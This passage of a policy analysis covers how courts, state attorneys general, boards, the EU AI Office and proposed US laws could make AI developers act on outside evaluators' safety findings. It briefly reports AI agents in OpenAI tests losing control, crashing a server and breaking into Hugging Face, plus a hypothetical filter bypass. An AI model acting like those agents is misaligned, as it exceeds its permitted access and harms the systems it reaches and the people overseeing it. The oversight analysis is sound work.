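*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that the state wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted each misleading communication as a violation. A California appeals court counted violations this way in 2022 when it upheld penalties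 of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

An injunction might matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Ho also thought the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement could end that exchange early.

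Bonta's other claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on any promise, so a company couldn't avoid it by promising less. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers a large part of the public and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. But the claim may succeed only after something has gone wrong, as it had here. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suing to stop a disaster before it happens.

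States can also sue executives. In a suit about harm from ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). A personal judgment might worry an executive even if the company could easily pay the fine.

### Directors who ignore a warning

A company's directors can stop a release without going to court, and in principle shareholders can sue them for failing to. Under Delaware law, where many large American companies incorporate, shareholders bring such a claim on the company's behalf and must show that the directors acted in bad faith. They usually do this by proving that the directors had no system for hearing about a central risk, or knew of serious warnings and did nothing.

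After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge in 2021 let shareholders proceed with a claim that the board had failed to monitor aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. The money went to Boeing because the claim was for the company's losses, not those of the victims' families.

An evaluator can strengthen a shareholder claim against directors by addressing its report to the board, since the directors couldn't later deny knowing about the problem. But a board that reads the report, takes advice and decides to release the model probably wouldn't be held liable, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith. Shareholders also have the best chance of winning when directors let the company break the law, and a voluntary safety promise isn't law.

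Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue over how the directors balance the two, but members of the public cannot sue, even if the purpose is to benefit them.

### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

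OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. OpenAI had proposed to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business, but kept it in control after pressure from both attorneys general. In October 2025 they agreed, with conditions, not to object to the restructuring.

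Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

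The committee therefore has the power to stop a release but no stated duty to do so. It can read an evaluator's report that a safeguard has failed and still approve the release without explaining why.

If OpenAI took away the committee's power, or released a model that the committee had halted, California could take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. If the committee had approved the release, the state would have to argue that the committee's members had breached their duties to the mission, which would be much harder to prove. The memorandum sets no penalty in either case, though California's attorney general keeps all other legal powers. Delaware's attorney general could presumably also sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

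Neither side can end the memorandum alone, which makes it far more durable than a safety framework. But although OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, the memorandum doesn't expressly require the state's consent. California could reply that removing the committee's power to halt releases would be a breach, because the memorandum states that the committee "will continue to have" it. The nonprofit's control also lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. California can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review some major transactions, but the memorandum has no similar provision for examining a model.

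Outsiders have little chance of enforcing these commitments. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, asked California for "relator" status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). An evaluator whose warning the committee had ignored would need the same permission.

When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. There is now some evidence that the nonprofit does so. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards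 the restructuring as a major loss for the public, accepts this testimony as evidence of compliance. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know which models were delayed or why, so the testimony doesn't show whether the committee could win a serious dispute.

The campaign's other findings are less favourable. It found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Even after the nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, nine of its 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

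During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the tests, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines its approval right. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the power to halt stated in the memorandum applies to releases.

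California's November suit names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company, but its claims are for public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the memorandum, that law provides for civil penalties.

### A release two weeks after a bad finding

Suppose a developer has published this promise: "We will delay release if an outside evaluator finds that our safeguards fail." On 1 March, an evaluator reports that it got past the developer's filter in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer releases the model on 15 March anyway.

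| Who could act | Before 15 March | After 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee with powers like those at OpenAI | Halt the release the same day | Require repairs |
| The evaluator, if its contract repeats the promise | Ask a judge for an emergency order | Seek an order to withdraw the model, or damages that would probably be small |
| A state attorney general | Ask a judge for an emergency order, if the office knows about the finding | Sue for penalties and changes in practice |
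| The FTC | Probably nothing | Investigate, perhaps for years, and seek an order with outside assessors |
| Shareholders | Urge the board to wait | Sue the directors, most plausibly after an accident |

The attorney general is better placed than the table might suggest, because Californian courts can stop a company that proposes to break the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could sue before the release. To prevent the release, however, it would have to learn of the finding and persuade a judge within two weeks. At the pace of the OpenAI case, it would not file until about 11 July, when the public would have had the model for nearly four months. If the developer had published the model's weights, no court could recall every copy.

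The developer might also delete its promise on 2 March. Deleting it would weaken the state's deception claim, though customers who had relied on the old wording could still have a grievance. The deletion would not affect the evaluator's contract, which the developer can't rewrite alone, or the committee's power, which never depended on the promise.

Secrecy would probably protect the developer better than deletion. If the evaluation agreement is confidential, or lets the developer delay publication by two weeks, the attorney general may not learn of the finding until after the release. The parties could solve this with a clause requiring the evaluator to send its report to the attorney general and the company on the same day.

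## What laws in force can compel

A regulator with a safety statute can act even if a developer has broken no contract and misled no one. If an evaluator gets past a developer's filter in 30 of 100 attempts, the European Commission can run its own tests on the model and order the company to repair or withdraw it. California's attorney general can seek a penalty only if releasing the model breaks one of the company's own rules or the company has misled the public about it. Neither can punish a company merely for disregarding an evaluator. Congress has passed no comparable law, though a bill called the FRONTIER Act would require testing.

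### From an alert to an order in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in Europe, a category defined mainly by training compute. The company has to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply wherever the company is based, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They took effect in August 2025, but the Commission, acting through its AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

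An outside warning can formally reach the AI Office through the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. A private evaluator like METR cannot issue an alert and would have to persuade the panel to do so. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

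The AI Office also accepts complaints about a model's provider from companies that build products on the model, and confidential reports of violations from people who work with the provider. An evaluator under contract to a developer may well count as someone who works with it. If so, the evaluator could send the AI Office a finding that the developer had redacted from the public report.

The AI Office would usually begin by requesting documents. It can then evaluate the model if the documents don't show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the evaluation on its behalf. An expert's findings under such an appointment are part of an official evaluation and can support an order, whereas a report the same expert writes for the developer is only evidence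 that the Commission can use or disregard.

How much an appointed expert could see depends partly on procedural rules that the Commission published in draft in March 2026. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. According to Uuk's (2026) *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the draft specifies that this covers model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission could also make the provider switch off any logging that would let the provider watch the tests. Uuk welcomed these provisions but found that the draft set no rule on how long an evaluation should last. Uuk also asked for explicit access to versions of the model without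 safeguards, which AISI can already test with a developer's agreement.

If the official evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may require the company to mitigate that risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it may also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

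Before making such a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can adopt a decision that makes the offer binding. The company then can't quietly edit its commitment, as it could under any voluntary framework. This is probably the most likely way for a case to end if the developer would rather rebuild its filter than fight over a recall.

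The European Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Grounds for a fine are breaching duties under the Act, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and disobeying a required measure. The rule on access is especially useful because a company that refuses evaluators access commits a breach even if nobody can prove that its model is dangerous. The Commission has to show intent or negligence in each case, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

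In the example of a bad finding on 1 March and a release on 15 March, the AI Office would have only two weeks to learn of the report, obtain documents, run its own tests and hear the company. The draft rules included interim measures that would let the Commission keep a model off the market in the meantime. But as Uuk read the draft, the Commission could use this power only before formal proceedings opened, and the text didn't expressly cover models already on sale. Uuk also noticed that the Act and the draft both refer to periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company disobeys, but that neither sets out the grounds, procedure or maximum amount for them.

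The Act also has limits that better procedure would not fix. An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to the European market, so a company could comply by leaving Europe and selling the same model elsewhere. A research prototype that a company never offers to Europeans, like one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, may fall outside the Act. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

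### What signing the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks without specifying how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

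The signatory then sends the AI Office a report on the model, along with any reports it has from outside evaluators. It has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state whether, and how, the evaluators' input informed its decision to go ahead. This is close to a duty to respond, but the Code doesn't require an answer to each finding. A company that released a model with a filter that fails 30 times in 100 would have to mention its evaluators, though a single sentence might be enough.

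The Code also has a halting clause, under which signatories go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, or by withholding, restricting or recalling it. The clause is firmer than most in companies' own frameworks because it applies to every signatory, covers development and internal use, and makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

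But the company still defines "acceptable" and decides whether the model meets that definition, as it does under its own framework. The difference under the Code is that the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can use its legal powers to open an investigation if it finds the reasoning poor.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on it to show compliance with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the European Commission in some other way. Breaking the Code weakens a signatory's evidence of compliance but is not in itself an offence under the Act. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused when the Code came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's own duties still apply to both companies.

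### Four months of enforcement

The European Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a required measure or a fine under these powers between August and early December 2026. This fits its earlier plan. The AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and the Commission described them as its first tool for checking compliance. The Commission expected to continue and perhaps intensify them after August, and to use its formal powers only where the dialogues were not enough.

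Outsiders can't tell whether the talks are working. Developers may be fixing problems quietly because they know that an order could follow, or the AI Office may be reluctant to confront them. The draft rules would not help outsiders tell which, because they did not provide for publishing evaluation results. Uuk asked the Commission to add such a provision. Soares (2026) observed in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the powers arrived only days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. That incident gave the AI Office an obvious subject for its first inquiry.

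The Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises large online platforms, is probably the best guide to what comes next. Its main duties for those platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The first fine, of €120 million against X, came in December 2025, about two years after that case began. A frontier model may be obsolete in two years, so at a similar pace an order to mitigate risks or withdraw the model would matter far more than a fine.

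### How California holds a company to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state does not decide how safe a model must be. The framework must cover, among other matters, the company's risk thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal use.

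A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue over these violations, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

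Under California's SB 53, a developer that wrote that it "will delay" a release after a bad finding breaks the law if it releases on schedule anyway, but one that wrote that it "may delay" does not. The law therefore makes a firm promise more valuable to the public but riskier for the company that makes it, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may".

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. In the March example, the developer could delete its promise on 2 March, release the model on 15 March and publish the change on 1 April. The attorney general could reasonably argue that the old text remained binding until the company published the new one, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

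Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and describing the role of third-party evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the company writes all of these documents. SB 53 gives no official the right to test the model or read the evaluator's full report, although the attorney general could subpoena the report in an investigation.

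Even serious incidents can fall below the law's reporting threshold. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" when it results in death or bodily injury, and the summer's break-ins caused neither. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), campaigners want a lower threshold that would cover such cases.

Legislators had considered stronger rules. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and prohibited them from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to commission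 independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The committee called the approach "very light-touch" in its analysis of the final text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Under SB 53, an evaluator's finding has legal consequences only if the company has committed in its own framework to take such findings into account, or if the company lies about the finding. The same finding could have helped the state prove under SB 1047 that a release was illegal, regardless of what the company had promised.

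### California's laws on evaluators

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about evaluators. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 sets up a public registry, and from 2029 nobody may carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering.

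Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. Under its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), SB 813 cannot be read as requiring a developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The bill's sponsor describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney).

AB 1405 also requires an audit report to list remediation measures for any deficiencies, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes, but the company that commissioned the report has no duty to carry them out. If somebody later sues over harm from the model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq takes this to mean that an audit may count in the company's favour. It could easily count against the company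 too, if the report listed a repair that the company never made.

The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify, but a test of whether users can bypass a bioweapons filter might not, unless the framework commits the developer to a filter that works. The evaluators who produce the most alarming findings may therefore not need to register.

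Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given a bad finding more effect. In the first version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private organisations that could certify a model and later decertify it. A certified developer sued over injury or damage would have started with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Losing the certificate would have removed that presumption, so the developer would have had a financial reason to fix what the certifier found. But a lenient certifier could have protected a careless company against its victims' claims. Legislators dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

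Newsom wanted to go further almost immediately, and his executive order of 18 September brought forward the deadlines for both laws. The criteria for IVOs are now due by May 2027 instead of January 2028. He also asked for advice on requiring frontier companies to embed an IVO in their labs for regular audits and evaluations, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

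The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They recommended that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports.

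Unlike the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, an IVO under the proposal would hold a state licence and report to the state even if the company disliked the result. The group also suggested that officials consider assigning evaluators to companies so that a developer could not choose a lenient one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Separately, the state could order an emergency shutdown.

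None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That promise doesn't mention compulsory evaluation. Even if the legislature enacts the whole package, an IVO's finding will bind a developer only if the bill attaches a consequence to it.

### New York and Illinois

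New York at first went further than California. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early draft had also required yearly independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the vote. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text modelled on California's SB 53. That change removed the prohibition on deployment.

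The bar would have mattered a great deal to evaluators because a judge would have applied the test, with the evaluator's report as evidence, and the developer could not have loosened it by rewriting its framework. But "unreasonable risk" is vague, and a developer could have spent years disputing it in court.

The remaining provisions are stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027.

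Illinois has a law similar to California's, according to CalMatters, and the Carnegie report discussed below counts it among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

### Should disclosure come first?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the fullest defence of California's approach, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The paper begins with an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and has public bodies check their claims. Later legislation can then draw on several years of frameworks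 and incident reports.

The case has some merit. If California had set a maximum failure rate for safety filters in 2024, it might have chosen the wrong test, and companies would have been training models to pass it ever since. Disclosure has also already been useful. Anyone can compare published frameworks, and Zhu could not have studied how companies weaken them if the companies had kept them private.

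Ziosi and colleagues do not present SB 53 as sufficient. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. After working on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, joined OpenAI.

Critics mainly object that the state has few ways to check what companies disclose. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the law risks being enforced only in egregious cases. The group could quote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which gave "trust but verify" its name. Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing SB 1047. It warned that transparency alone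 was insufficient and cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the evidence.

The objection is sound, because SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. An official who suspects that a company's summary is too favorable can ask questions or start an investigation but, unlike the European Commission, has no standing right to send in a tester. The evidence dilemma is also a poor reason to leave out audits, since audits produce evidence. A legislature unsure which safeguards work could require outside evaluation now and decide later what should follow from a bad result.

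A better argument for delay is that evaluators are scarce, and compulsory audits for every large developer might have filled the gap with firms that do only superficial checks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that an organisation tends to do the minimum when it undergoes an assessment only because the law requires it. That can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, argued instead that companies may already test for show and that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

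Both may be right about different companies. A developer that invites evaluators in and listens to them could become more guarded once their findings have legal effect. But one that would rather not know what evaluators might find will change only if it is forced to, and a disclosure law lets it publish a framework that requires little and comply with it fully. The events of 2026 have strengthened Bauer-Kahan's case, and Newsom, who vetoed compulsory audits in 2024, is now promoting a report that recommends them.

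### Who can order what

| Law | Who can order what | On whose finding | Is ignoring an evaluator itself a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand information and access, require mitigation, restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, and impose fines | Its own, including evaluations by experts it appoints | No, but disobeying the Commission is |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody can give orders under the Code, but the Commission considers it when applying the Act | The company's own judgement of whether the risk is acceptable | No, but signatories explain whether and how evaluators informed the decision |
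| California, SB 53 | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | A court's, that the company broke its framework, misled the public or failed to publish or report | Only if the company's framework promises to act on the evaluator's finding |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The Government Operations Agency can remove an evaluator's designation or registration, but cannot give developers orders | The agency's, about the evaluator | No |
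| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | A court's, that the company broke the law | No general duty to follow one; the bar on unreasonably risky releases is gone |
| California, November 2026 proposals (not law) | The state could order an emergency shutdown | Officials', drawing on unredacted reports from licensed IVOs | Not unless the eventual bill makes it one |

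## Deciding which developers are covered

A company outside a law's scope can ignore every finding it receives. Legislators have to set that scope before anyone knows which models will prove dangerous, and they usually use numerical thresholds, such as the computing power used in training or the company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, has unusually detailed thresholds. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators and respond to their recommendations.

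### The bill and its prospects

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its safety duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), that would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They put the rules for frontier developers in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring,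 2026).

Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December, but the bill's prospects changed in November when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

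Trahan has published only a summary of the rewrite. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one. They will also need Republican votes, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 senators and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. The July text is still the best guide to how an American duty might work.

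### Three tiers of duty

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, first by training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, and then by money. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) | Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
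| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months; answer the IVO's recommendations |

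Under the bill, only very large developers would have to respond to an evaluator's findings. A large developer's auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework and could recommend improvements. The company would have to publish the audit but wouldn't have to carry out the recommendations. The bill is still stronger than California's SB 53 for large developers because a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't comply just by writing a weak one.

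A developer has to add its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own, which should stop it from avoiding a tier by splitting into smaller companies. But the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, but changing the phrase to "directly or through an intermediary" would remove the ambiguity.

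### The override of state law

The July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the similar Illinois law as the targets. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, so the July text would probably not block a suit like California's against OpenAI.

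The bill imposes duties only on developers large enough for its tiers, but its override of state law protects any company that builds or trains an AI model. California could not require an audit of a developer too small for those tiers, however dangerous its model.

States would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that favours compulsory audits, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

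Industry wants a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity and adoption. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, and those that bind a handful of frontier developers can account for little of it. A stronger, more modest argument for a single rulebook is that filing nearly the same framework in three states doesn't improve safety.

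Under Trahan's summary of 19 November, the override would become a minimum standard, so states could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one. A state could then cover the developers Congress left out, depending on how the final text defines "more protective". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on whether to override state law at all.

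### Where other laws draw the line

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year for the main duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |

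Europe's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and crossing it creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, if the model's capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

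The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for a large developer is much lower than California's. It is an average of about $17 million a year over three years, compared with $500 million, although the company must also have spent $1 billion on AI. The threshold for a very large developer is an average of about $1.7 billion a year. The developers that would have to answer an evaluator are therefore a narrower group than those that already have to publish frameworks in California.

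Other legislators have mostly reused the same thresholds. A failed Utah bill combined 10²⁶ operations with $500 million in annual revenue, and the White House still called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes a much harsher proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause systems above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists.

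### What each test misses

A company can estimate training compute before training begins, so it knows in advance which duties will apply, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But compute only measures the effort put into training, and some developers build more capable models with less of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of Europe's threshold and a thirtieth of America's.

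A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but it doesn't clearly count the compute used to train the large model. Even a very large developer might therefore release a capable small model without the report that a new frontier model requires. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million.

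Revenue indicates whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do. A revenue test would also apply too late to a company that trains a dangerous model before selling anything. Spending is a better sign of serious development, and a spending test would cover companies funded by investors, but it can lead to accounting disputes. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", so a developer that received free computing time from a partner could argue that it had spent nothing.

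Measured capability is the criterion closest to what matters, but it is circular as a legal test, because someone must evaluate the model to learn whether its developer must submit to evaluation. The developer would normally run that first test itself and would have an incentive not to test thoroughly. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every developer above a low compute threshold to run a short standard test, and applying the full duties to those whose models score well.

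A regulator with the power to designate could add a model that meets none of these tests. It would first have to know that the model existed, and then defend its choice in court while the company kept selling. Designation also lets officials favour one company or punish another, though written criteria and a quick appeal would reduce that risk. The FRONTIER Act gives officials no such power, so they could not move a company into a higher tier even after a bad finding.

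### Four developers

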